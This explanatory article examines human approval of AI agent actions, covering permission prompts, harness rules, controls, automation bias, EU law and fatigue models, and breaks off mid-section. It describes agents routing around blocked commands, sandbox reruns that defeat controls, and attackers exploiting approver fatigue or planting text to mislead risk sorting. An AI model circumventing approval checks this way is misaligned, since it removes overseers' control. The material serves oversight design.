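# Procedural limits on human approval of AI agent actions

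## What an approval step is and what can limit it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files, send messages or move money as well as produce text. Because some of these actions do irreversible harm, many agent products include an approval step, where the agent must stop until a person, the approver, allows or refuses its next action. The approver usually sees a permission prompt, which is a short yes-or-no question on screen. How much protection the step gives depends on the approver's state, since they may be tired, hurried or too trusting. Organisations can set rules for when a request needs approval, how long the approval must take and what the approver must check. They can also add technical barriers that stay in force whatever the approver does.

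### From proposal to execution

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" (a tilde). In a Linux or macOS command shell, a bare tilde means the user's home directory, which holds their documents and settings. The agent did not mark the tilde as a literal character, so its command deleted the home directory. Suppose the same request comes up in a product with an approval step.

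The model cannot access the disk directly. It writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool (here the shell) and the command to run, say `rm -rf ~`. A program around the model, called the harness, receives the call and executes it, so any check has to happen after the harness receives the call and before it executes it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness compares the call with the user's rules in a fixed order and applies the first rule that matches. It checks deny rules, which block an action, then ask rules, which force a prompt, then allow rules, which let the action run without one.

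If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's mode. In Manual mode, the user gets a prompt for most commands that do more than read. In auto mode, Anthropic's default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews most of these actions instead. A model or classifier in this role is called an automated reviewer. Claude Code also keeps a list of critical paths, including the home directory. When it recognises a command that would delete one of them, it shows a prompt in the terminal, even in auto mode, and no allow rule can override this.

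The prompt for a shell command contains a one-line description, the command, and a question with up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. A saved "don't ask again" for a shell command also covers later sessions in the same code repository, so one keystroke can approve future requests. The prompt does not list the files that the command will change, which Zhong and colleagues count as a general fault of approval prompts. They point out that a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet a yes authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. If that command contains a tilde, the approver has to notice it and know that a shell can read it as the home directory.

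If the user approves a command, the harness runs it with the user's own privileges and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next call. A session may include hundreds of these cycles. If the user refuses without comment, Claude Code stops the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working. A refusal therefore blocks one action without ruling out the goal behind it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to try to find another path after a denial.

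Approval before execution is one form of human oversight. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) also describes review after execution and escalation triggers, which let the agent run until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, halts it. Review after execution suits edits that the user can roll back, but it cannot restore a deleted home directory that has no backup.

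### Thresholds, minimum times and checklists

A procedural control is a rule about how people must behave, and it works only if they follow it.

A decision threshold is a condition, fixed in advance, that makes approval, refusal or escalation compulsory. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) gives a working example from a platform where agents help run scientific computing workflows. Agents may freely read logs and edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories. In the platform's "approve" setting, the user must confirm every workflow submission. The user must also confirm any write elsewhere in the home directory, because such a write could alter the agent's own permissions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives the general form, which is to block the most dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how reversible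 they are and how much damage they could do. This sorting is hard because coarse categories stop safe actions, fine ones are a burden to maintain, and a dangerous action classified as harmless never reaches a person.

In both examples, software triggers the approval prompt, so the threshold is partly technical. But if a person's answer decides the outcome, the protection depends on the quality of that answer.

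A minimum review time bars the approver from answering until a set interval has passed. For example, when an agent asks to change the structure of a live database, the approve button might stay disabled for thirty seconds. The delay is meant to protect the time margin, the time available for a decision minus the time needed to make it properly. If reading the script carefully takes ninety seconds and the maintenance window leaves sixty, the margin is minus thirty seconds, and the delay does not improve it. A delay can prevent a reflex click when there is plenty of time, but it cannot add time or make anyone read. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on supervising automated industrial plants, that an operator who has to act quickly can do so only on minimum information.

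When Claude Code asks the user to approve a critical deletion in auto mode, the terminal shows a two-minute countdown. If the user does not respond in that time, the harness denies the command as a safe default. This maximum wait keeps an unattended session moving, but it does not set a minimum time for the approver to read the request.

A checklist requires the approver to confirm specific points before an approval counts. For a deletion, these might be the full path the command resolves to, the existence of a backup, and the reason the task needs the deletion. Checking the path would be enough to expose the tilde, provided the approver works it out rather than just ticking the box. Bainbridge described the same weakness in control rooms. Making operators keep a log was a classic way to hold their attention, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

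### The hierarchy of controls

An engineering control is a technical barrier that works whether or not anyone is paying attention. In a sandbox, for instance, the operating system limits which files a command can reach. If a sandbox confined `rm -rf ~` to the project folder, the command could not delete the rest of the home directory, even if a person had approved it.

The distinction between procedural and engineering controls comes from occupational safety. The *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks five ways to deal with a workplace hazard. The right-hand column below applies them to an AI agent.

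| Level, most preferred first | In a workplace | For an agent that deletes files |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the hazard at its source | Give the agent no tool that can delete |
| Substitution | Use a safer alternative | Move files to a holding area from which the user can restore them |
| Engineering controls | Put a barrier between hazard and worker | Run commands in a sandbox; block deletion of named paths |
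| Administrative controls | Change how people work, through training, job rotation or rest breaks | Decision thresholds, minimum review times, checklists |
| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirators, hard hats | Backups, loosely: the hazard stays, and they help only those who keep them up |

Elimination, substitution and engineering controls rank higher in the hierarchy of controls because they act "without significant human interaction", whereas administrative controls and protective equipment require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. An approval step is an administrative control, and so is every rule for how approvers use it.

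The ranking is a working rule. NIOSH orders the levels by "general effectiveness" across many hazards, and its older wording called the methods at the top only "potentially more" effective. Whether the order holds for agents is a question for evidence, and one reason to doubt it is that an agent, unlike a solvent in a fume hood, can look for a way around a control. An agent blocked from using `rm` can delete files with a line of Python, as Zhong and colleagues document, and Anthropic warns that its command rules are not a security boundary around a program. Sandboxes also stop legitimate work, and many harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, which turns the engineering control back into a permission prompt. According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls keep users from interfering with them, need minimal action from users and do not make the work harder. A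 sandbox with this rerun option does poorly on all three criteria.

The attitude behind the ranking is also open to objection. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, criticises the study of how people work with machines for habitually treating human variability as a liability to eliminate or control. The paper calls variability an indispensable asset and argues that few of the field's own common solutions would work without it. An approver can notice that an agent has misunderstood the task, which a list of forbidden paths cannot do. This is a good reason to keep a person somewhere in the process, though it does not show that a permission prompt is the right place.

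### Four outcomes, and what an approval rate hides

An action is either safe or dangerous, and the approver either allows or refuses it. Allowing a safe action is a correct approval, and refusing a dangerous one is a correct refusal. Allowing a dangerous action is a miss, and refusing a safe one is a false alarm.

A careless approver and a careful one can have similar approval rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. The careless approver says yes to everything, for an approval rate of 100%. The careful one reads each request, catches 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 20 of the 990 safe ones. This approver therefore approves 970 safe requests and 1 dangerous one, a rate of 97.1%. The share of correct decisions is even more misleading, because it is higher for the careless approver (99%) than for the careful one (97.9%).

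In general, if *p* is the share of dangerous requests, *f* the share of safe requests that the approver refuses and *m* the share of dangerous requests that the approver lets through, then

approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *pm*.

With *f* fixed, going from perfect vigilance (*m* = 0) to none (*m* = 1) raises the approval rate by *p*, here one percentage point. When most requests are safe, good and bad approvers both have high approval rates, so the high rate among Claude Code users alone is not enough to tell which kind they are. A correct approval does not prove care either, because someone can approve `python3 setup.py` without reading it and the command can happen to be safe.

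Measuring *m* requires knowing which requests were dangerous. A seeded test makes this possible by placing known dangerous requests among the real ones and recording whether the approver catches them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting such requests, which it calls canaries, and suggests that a missed canary should trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Bainbridge had objected to a similar practice, arguing that if designers artificially increase the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, the operators will stop trusting the system. Telling approvers about each canary afterwards would probably reduce this problem, but it would also remind them that they are being tested.

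### Automation bias, complacency and habituation

Bainbridge's paper is the usual starting point for explaining why capable people miss things when a machine does most of the work. Its central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution becomes. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not automate, along with the job of monitoring the rest. People are bad at watching for rare events, and the skills and knowledge they need to step in fade without use. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible, because the computer is installed to decide better or faster than a person, yet a person must judge whether its decisions are acceptable.

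The argument also applies to agents, with two qualifications. An agent waits at an approval step while the approver thinks, unlike a chemical process, which keeps running. The approver also often knows better than the agent what the task was for. Even an approver who is a weaker programmer than the agent can know that the home directory should not be deleted.

In a 1997 review, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley supplied much of the later vocabulary by distinguishing the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying too heavily on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help, and is commonly caused by false alarms. These often occur because designers balance false alarms against missed detections without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Approval prompts for harmless commands can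 provoke a similar reaction. Zhong and colleagues describe users who respond by approving everything blindly or by switching to "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs without asking. Abuse is automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. The role of an approver who only presses yes so that the agent can continue nearly fits this description.

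Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, or to overlook what it fails to flag. Accepting a wrong proposal is an error of commission, as when a user believes an agent's false claim that its command removes a stray file. Overlooking what the system did not flag is an error of omission, as when the agent also changes a settings file without a prompt and the user never checks. Complacency is monitoring the system less closely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, combined research on both and gave attention a central role in each. On their account, complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation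 bias.

That last conclusion is a serious objection to procedural controls that only instruct people, such as a rule that says "review carefully", but less so to rules that change the situation in which people decide. For example, a threshold that reduces the number of prompts also reduces the approver's workload, which includes the number and difficulty of the requests and everything else the approver has to do.

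Habituation is the weakening of a person's attention to something they have seen many times, in this case the approval prompt more than the action it proposes. Writers on agents often call it approval fatigue. To an observer, it looks the same as automation bias, because both lead to quick approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds another cause of quick approvals, the need to keep moving under delivery pressure, and warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust. Reducing the number of prompts may well help someone who has stopped noticing them, but it does little for someone who reads every request and believes the agent.

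### When the approver is also the user

Delivery pressure is hard to separate from the approver's role, because the person who answers a coding agent's prompts is usually the one who set the task and wants it finished. Mitchell and colleagues object to this double role and recommend role separation, so that nobody who oversees an agent benefits from the output they are asked to approve. A false alarm takes up the user's time immediately, whereas the harm from a missed problem may come much later or fall on someone else.

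How serious the conflict is depends partly on who bears the loss. A developer who approves the deletion of their own home directory already has every reason to get it right, so more care about motives would not have prevented the mistake with the tilde. The conflict is more serious when the files belong to customers, or when a manager counts finished tasks but not prevented accidents. An independent approver is more impartial but also needs more time. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An independent approver has no such preparation before receiving an agent's request, and may not know what the user asked for.

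## What laws, standards and guidance ask of the approver

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal duty of human oversight, does not require an approval step. It applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use as safety components of regulated products or in sensitive areas such as education, credit scoring and asylum. A coding agent is therefore not high-risk just because it can delete a home directory.

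The duty is also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed key obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Annex I).

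### The wording of Article 14

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and halt the system "in a safe state". These powers let overseers intervene, but the list does not require the system to wait for approval, or specify how long an overseer should look or what they should check.

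An agent that runs freely while someone sits beside a stop button could therefore meet the Act's wording. This is less clear for a command like `rm -rf ~`, which may finish before anyone reaches the button and deletes files that nobody can recover without a backup. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy, so a provider (the system's developer) would find it hard to defend an agent that can do irreversible damage with neither an approval step nor a technical barrier. But the Act leaves the choice of measures to providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system).

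Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that a duty to enable awareness of it is weaker than a duty to reduce it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a notification requirement, which a paragraph in the user manual would satisfy. Such a paragraph would probably do little, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, it should be read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

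Even on that reading, the duty falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer decides how many requests each approver handles and how much training they get. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible to read such a duty into this article too. If courts disagree, an employer who gives one person 500 approvals a day may not break any explicit rule on automation bias.

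A regulator would also struggle to prove a breach. One bad approval rarely shows bias, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect proof to rest on expert testimony about the conditions of oversight, including time stamps that show how fast someone decided. In some fields, people disagree about the right answer. In one of their examples, a provider of hiring software treats a group's selection rate as fair if it is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75%, which falls short of the provider's threshold, yet the deployer may still judge the process fair. Requests from agents are often easier to judge after the fact. For example, few people would dispute that deleting a home directory was a mistake.

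A promise of human review can also determine whether Article 14 applies. Under Article 6(3), some systems in the sensitive areas are not classed as high-risk, for instance if they are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, so a token review could help take a system outside the Act's oversight rules. European data protection law is stricter about reviews that are only a formality. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in the SCHUFA credit-scoring case the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the automated score had been decisive, even where a person had full power to decide otherwise.

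A technical standard may add more detail. DIN, the German standards body, published a draft European standard on human oversight in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on overload, and on testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it. A testing requirement in the final version would go further than the wording of Article 14. But the draft is aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it may not do much about workload. Meanwhile, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has issued a guideline on Article 14.

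### A second person

Article 14(5) comes closer to an approval step. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, fields in which a false match can lead to someone's detention.

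How much a second person adds depends on the word "separately". Suppose one reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and the other 20%. If their errors are independent, both confirm the same false match in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of cases. If every false match that fools the better reviewer also fools the other, the figure is 10%, and the second person has added nothing. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI systems, gives the general bounds for two controls that fail with probabilities *a* and *b*:

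max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

Srivastava advises using these bounds unless someone has demonstrated independence. Two reviewers look at the same blurred image and perhaps the same confidence score, so their errors are likely to overlap. The draft European standard has a clause on reviewer independence and another on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches. Such a barrier would be an engineering control that enforces a procedural one. It could ensure that two people had answered, but not that either had looked closely.

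### Human sign-off in health insurance

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer may use AI when reviewing requests for care, but only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, but the law sets no minimum time for the review.

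People who argue for such a minimum usually cite a dispute over Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the test did not match a diagnosis that Cigna would cover, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process used simple sorting software to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests, and that nobody was refused care because the reviews came after treatment.

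Most of what both sides say can be true, because they disagree largely about what the signature is for. If a mismatch of codes settles the decision, the doctor has nothing to read and adds nothing by signing, but if the decision calls for medical judgement, 1.2 seconds is not enough to exercise any. A review can still do harm after the patient has had the test, because the patient may have to pay for the test.

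A minimum review time would have affected Cigna's staffing at least as much as its doctors' attention. Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each and 10,000 hours at two minutes each. With a two-minute minimum, the insurer would have had to hire more doctors, deny fewer claims, or stop sending trivial mismatches to a doctor. That might be a good result even if no doctor read more carefully. But the minimum would also slow a reviewer who can correctly judge a simple claim in ten seconds. California sets maximum times instead, requiring insurers to decide by a deadline, because delay can also harm patients.

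### Guidance written for agents

Government and industry guidance on agents covers when to ask a person in much more detail. The agentic AI governance framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, especially before sensitive actions. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research and its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) list the framework's four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. The irreversibility trigger alone would cover the deletion of a home directory. Outlier behaviour is a less dependable trigger because a monitor has to notice that the behaviour is unusual before anyone can ask about it.

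The companion report says that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends combining approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight according to the risk and reversibility of the action. One of its examples is OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch actively on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Declining a task takes the approver out of the decision, which is closer to elimination in the hierarchy of controls than to a procedural rule.

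Bengio and colleagues also recommend graduated autonomy, in which an organisation relaxes approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This reduces workload, and may sacrifice little oversight if the approver had already stopped reading. But a good record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about rare dangerous ones, and it does not cover attacks the agent has never encountered. The report cites work by Google DeepMind, which anticipates attacks designed to exploit the approver by inducing approval fatigue or by presenting a harmful action with a harmless-looking summary.

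Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, gives more operational detail. Under its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, agents can read data without approval, low-risk writes go to a single reviewer, and financial transactions, data deletion and external messages need stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. Fixed rules must sort the requests, because if a language model did so after reading the same untrusted content as the agent, an attacker could plant text that caused the model to mark a dangerous request as low-risk.

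The AWS guidance warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, yet its baseline sends every low-risk write to a person. For a coding agent that edits files all day, this could mean hundreds of prompts. To reduce them, AWS allows persistent trust grants, which work like the "don't ask again" answer in Claude Code. It says that each grant should cover a specific command, parameter shape or resource, never a whole type of operation. Higher-risk operations should either need renewed confirmation or be ineligible for these grants.

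For the requests that remain, the reviewer should see the proposed action along with the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences. AWS wants a decision within a defined window, after which the system escalates the request or defaults to a safe option, normally a block. This window is a maximum wait, like the two-minute countdown in Claude Code, and the guidance sets no minimum. AWS also tells organisations to log notification and response times and look for signs of reviewer fatigue, but doesn't specify what response time or approval rate should cause concern.

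### Credit only for measured approval

Two proposals from autumn 2026 would let an organisation count its approvers as a safeguard only after showing that they catch errors. One of them, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), addresses banks, where such rules are missing. US banking agencies issued new guidance on managing model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI from it. Hsu previously headed the federal agency that supervises national banks, as Acting Comptroller of the Currency.

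Their working draft grades agents by autonomy. In tier T2, a person approves every material action and sees which resource it will affect. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when uncertain or when a defined hazard arises. For a bank to claim T2, its approval logs must show that people take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. Configuring the software to ask for approval is not enough. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, the agent counts as T3. The draft also suggests seeded tests, as Mitchell and colleagues do, using incorrect but harmless requests that the bank intercepts before they take effect.

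Reclassification matters because the grade helps determine which tests the system must pass. Hsu and colleagues add that a T4 agent, which acts without approval inside limits that software enforces, may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable. An organisation that found its approvers were not reading requests could therefore tighten the technical limits and ask for approval less often.

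The logs alone are a poor basis for such a judgement, because careful and careless approvers can have similar approval rates. Decision times are ambiguous too, since two seconds may be enough to judge a familiar command, and someone who knows the system records decision times can wait before clicking. Srivastava treats a fast median decision time combined with near-total approval as a sign of rubber-stamping, which is a reasonable ground for investigation.

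Srivastava's standard is much more demanding than a log review. An organisation must test its approvers with seeded errors at a realistic workload, and set the pass marks beforehand. It must also measure how often they reject correct proposals, since a reviewer who blocks everything is not an effective control. Approvers must have the authority to block or reverse the action, and must be able to escalate before the harm begins. For high-consequence risks, a team must not rely on its own measurement of its oversight.

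The statistics show how much testing this takes. If an approver catches all *n* seeded requests, the upper bound on their miss rate at confidence level *c* is

1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*),

provided that the tests are independent and resemble real requests. At 95% confidence, 29 catches in a row show a miss rate below 10%, 299 show one below 1%, and 2,995 show one below 0.1%. A single miss raises the number needed for the 10% mark from 29 to 46. An approver who handles 100 requests a day, one of them seeded, would need 299 working days to support a claim of 1%, by which time the agent's model would probably have changed. More frequent seeding would be quicker but could make the approver more alert than usual. Pooling results across a team is quicker too, though the average can hide one person who catches very little.

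Workload needs a separate limit, because a good score at ten requests an hour does not show that an approver can handle forty. If each request takes two minutes to read properly, forty requests take eighty minutes. Under Srivastava's default rules, exceeding the reviewers' capacity triggers escalation to a higher authority. Once the time margin is negative, the organisation therefore has to decide what to do, instead of leaving each approver to read faster. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, mentions a related failure in groups of interacting agents, where oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Hiring more approvers may not solve that problem.

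### The evidence behind the requirements

Sorted by what they require and what evidence they offer, the main texts compare as follows.

| Text | Main requirement | Time rule | Evidence that it reduces approvers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | General duty; a second person for remote biometric identification | None | None cited |
| California SB 1120 | Professional sign-off, with points to consider | No minimum | None cited |
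| Bengio and colleagues | Thresholds based on risk and reversibility | None | Company statements and usage data on the problem; no test of the remedy |
| AWS | Thresholds by risk tier; several reviewers for some actions | Maximum wait | None cited |
| Hsu and colleagues | Logs and seeded tests | Decision times as evidence; no fixed minimum | Research on automation bias; no trial of the scheme |
| Srivastava | Seeded tests, capacity limits, independent measurement | Escalation before harm begins | None; the paper says that nobody has validated the method |

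Laws seldom cite their evidence, so a missing citation matters little in a statute. However, the European Parliament did refer to experiments on over-reliance while the Act was being prepared, and Laux and Ruschemeier found no such explanation in the final recitals. Missing citations matter more in technical guidance, where readers have to choose between one reviewer and two, or between a narrow threshold and a broad one, without error rates to compare.

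The texts that cite research use it mainly to show that approvers stop paying attention. This research gives much less evidence about whether a given threshold, log or second reviewer would help. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter measure of effective oversight, which is how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Even a high score on seeded tests is only indirect evidence by this measure, because an approver may catch a planted error and still lack the power to prevent a real one.

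Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the European standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They say the standards might also include a checklist, verified by psychologists, of the causes of automation bias and the remedies for it. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to update their methods as new findings came in.

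## Mathematical models of how often and when to ask

Official guidance tells organisations to ask a person to approve risky actions, but rarely specifies how risky an action must be or how many requests one person can handle. Mathematical models give definite answers to both questions, but the answers depend heavily on each model's assumptions about the approver, which are seldom based on measurements of real people.

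### When a prompt is worth its cost

Suppose an agent proposes an action that is dangerous with probability *p* and would do harm worth *L* if it ran. The approver catches a dangerous action with probability *r* (one minus the miss rate *m*), and asking costs *c*, mostly in time and interruption. Without a prompt the expected harm is *pL*. With a prompt it is *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, so the prompt prevents harm worth *prL*. Asking is better than letting the action run when

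*prL* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*rL*).

Suppose a deletion could destroy files worth $2,000, a prompt takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time, and the approver catches 90% of dangerous actions. The agent should ask if the chance of danger is above 0.5/1,800, or about 1 in 3,600. For files worth $20, the threshold is 1 in 36. This arithmetic underlies guidance that sorts actions by reversibility, because an action the user can undo has a small loss *L*.

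The organisation can also block the action. Suppose the action has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the possible loss is again $2,000, and blocking a harmless action wastes $5 of work. On average, letting it run costs $20 and blocking it costs about $5. Ignoring the approver's false alarms, asking costs $2.50 if the approver catches 90% of dangerous actions and $16.50 if they catch 20%. With these numbers, asking costs less than blocking only if the approver catches more than about 78% of dangerous actions.

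Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same comparison to clarifying questions. Their agent asks one if the expected gain exceeds the mental effort it requires of the user. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), an adapted version of the rule was held to the same limit on interruptions as a rival agent. It asked about as many questions but scored 4.5 points lower. That test used a single threshold, so it is weak evidence against the rule in general.

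A bigger difficulty for approval steps is deciding who estimates *p*. An agent that thinks `rm -rf ~` removes a stray file will estimate the danger as near zero and won't ask for approval. The rule therefore needs an estimate from outside the agent, which brings back fixed lists of dangerous actions or a separate automated reviewer.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, extend the rule to how long a person should spend on each item. In their model, review removes the remaining risk at a rate κ per hour, an escaped error costs *K*, and an hour of the reviewer's time costs θ because other work is waiting. A reviewer who spends *t* hours on an item faces a total cost of θ*t* + *Kp*e^(−κ*t*). Minimising this gives a threshold and a review time:

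review only if *p* > θ / (κ*K*), and then for *t* = (1/κ) ln(κ*Kp*/θ).

The cost θ rises as the queue gets longer. In one illustration, riskier drafts become more common, which adds to the reviewers' work and raises the threshold from 10.6% to 32.9%. Under the model's formula, a draft with a 50% chance of error would get about 46 minutes of review before the change and 13 minutes after it. Reviewers therefore check each item less when more items are dangerous, even though the model doesn't assume laziness or automation bias.

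### What happens when approvers tire

If *r* falls with each request, a prompt also makes the approver worse at judging later ones. Suppose every extra request lowers the chance of catching a later danger by two percentage points, and the requests still to come carry expected harm *H*. The rule becomes

*prL* > *c* + 0.02*H*.

If *H* is $2,000, the cost of the 50-cent prompt rises to $40.50, nearly all of it from attention taken from later requests. The threshold for asking about the $2,000 deletion then rises from 1 in 3,600 to about 1 in 44.

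The two-point decline comes from Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which models an approver who is perfect up to a capacity of *C* requests and then gets steadily worse. At request number *l*, the approver's reliability is

*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, the approver catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

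Turan applied this curve to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard. They included disguised deletions, attempts to leak passwords, and harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of easily reinstalled packages. Turan labelled 42 of the actions safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Any action with a risk score above a chosen threshold went to the approver.

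| Turan's label | Cost if the action runs unasked | Cost if a person is asked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs and an approver who never tires, asking about everything costs 0.58 per action on average, and asking about nothing costs 14.5, so the lowest-cost policy in Turan's test was to ask about almost everything. But this result follows largely from the chosen cost of 50. If an action is either safe or should be blocked, these costs favour asking whenever the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2%.

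Adding fatigue changes the answer. With a capacity of *C* = 25, the fewest dangerous actions get through when 64% of all actions go to the approver. At that rate 42% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 57% when everything goes to the approver. The figures are 56% and 69% with a capacity of 10, and 22% and 39% with a capacity of 50. These percentages are high because the risk scorer did badly on this deliberately hard set, and Turan claims only the general pattern that asking more eventually makes the system less safe. The order of the actions also matters. Under the same formula, spreading the dangerous ones evenly through the list would lower the 57% to about 52%.

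An attacker could exploit such a curve by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that asked for approval of 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A policy that asked for approval of 26% failed in the same way, but only after the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions.

All of this follows from a curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from people. The curve leaves out recovery after a break and assumes that a fresh approver is perfect, which is too optimistic. The evidence that reviewers disagree about risk also comes from language models rather than people, with three models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict persona. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one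 45. This shows that instructions about risk tolerance can change a model's labels, but human approvers might agree more or less than these personas did.

Other curves are just as plausible. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), whose work Turan builds on, assume in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that people warm up before they tire. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then falls towards 50%. They too simulated the human. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that real reviewers' approval of agent-written code rose 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, but that rise does not by itself determine the shape of *r*(*l*).

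### One dangerous request in a hundred

A simple case shows how much depends on the curve. An approver with *C* = 25 receives 100 requests, and one of them, at a random position, is dangerous. The chance of catching it is the average of *r*(*l*) over the 100 positions:

- requests 1 to 25 contribute 25 × 1 = 25;
- requests 26 to 65 fall from 0.98 to 0.20 and contribute 23.6;
- requests 66 to 100 contribute 35 × 0.2 = 7.

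The total is 55.6, so the approver catches the dangerous request about 56% of the time.

A filter could forward 25 of the requests to the approver and let the other 75 run. If those 25 include the dangerous request 90% of the time, the overall chance of catching it is also 90%, because the approver reviews only 25 requests and catches the dangerous one whenever it is among them. A less accurate filter helps less, and one that forwards the dangerous request less than 56% of the time is worse than no filter. Picking 25 requests at random would be much worse than no filter, since it would include the dangerous one only 25% of the time.

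The number of forwarded requests matters as well.

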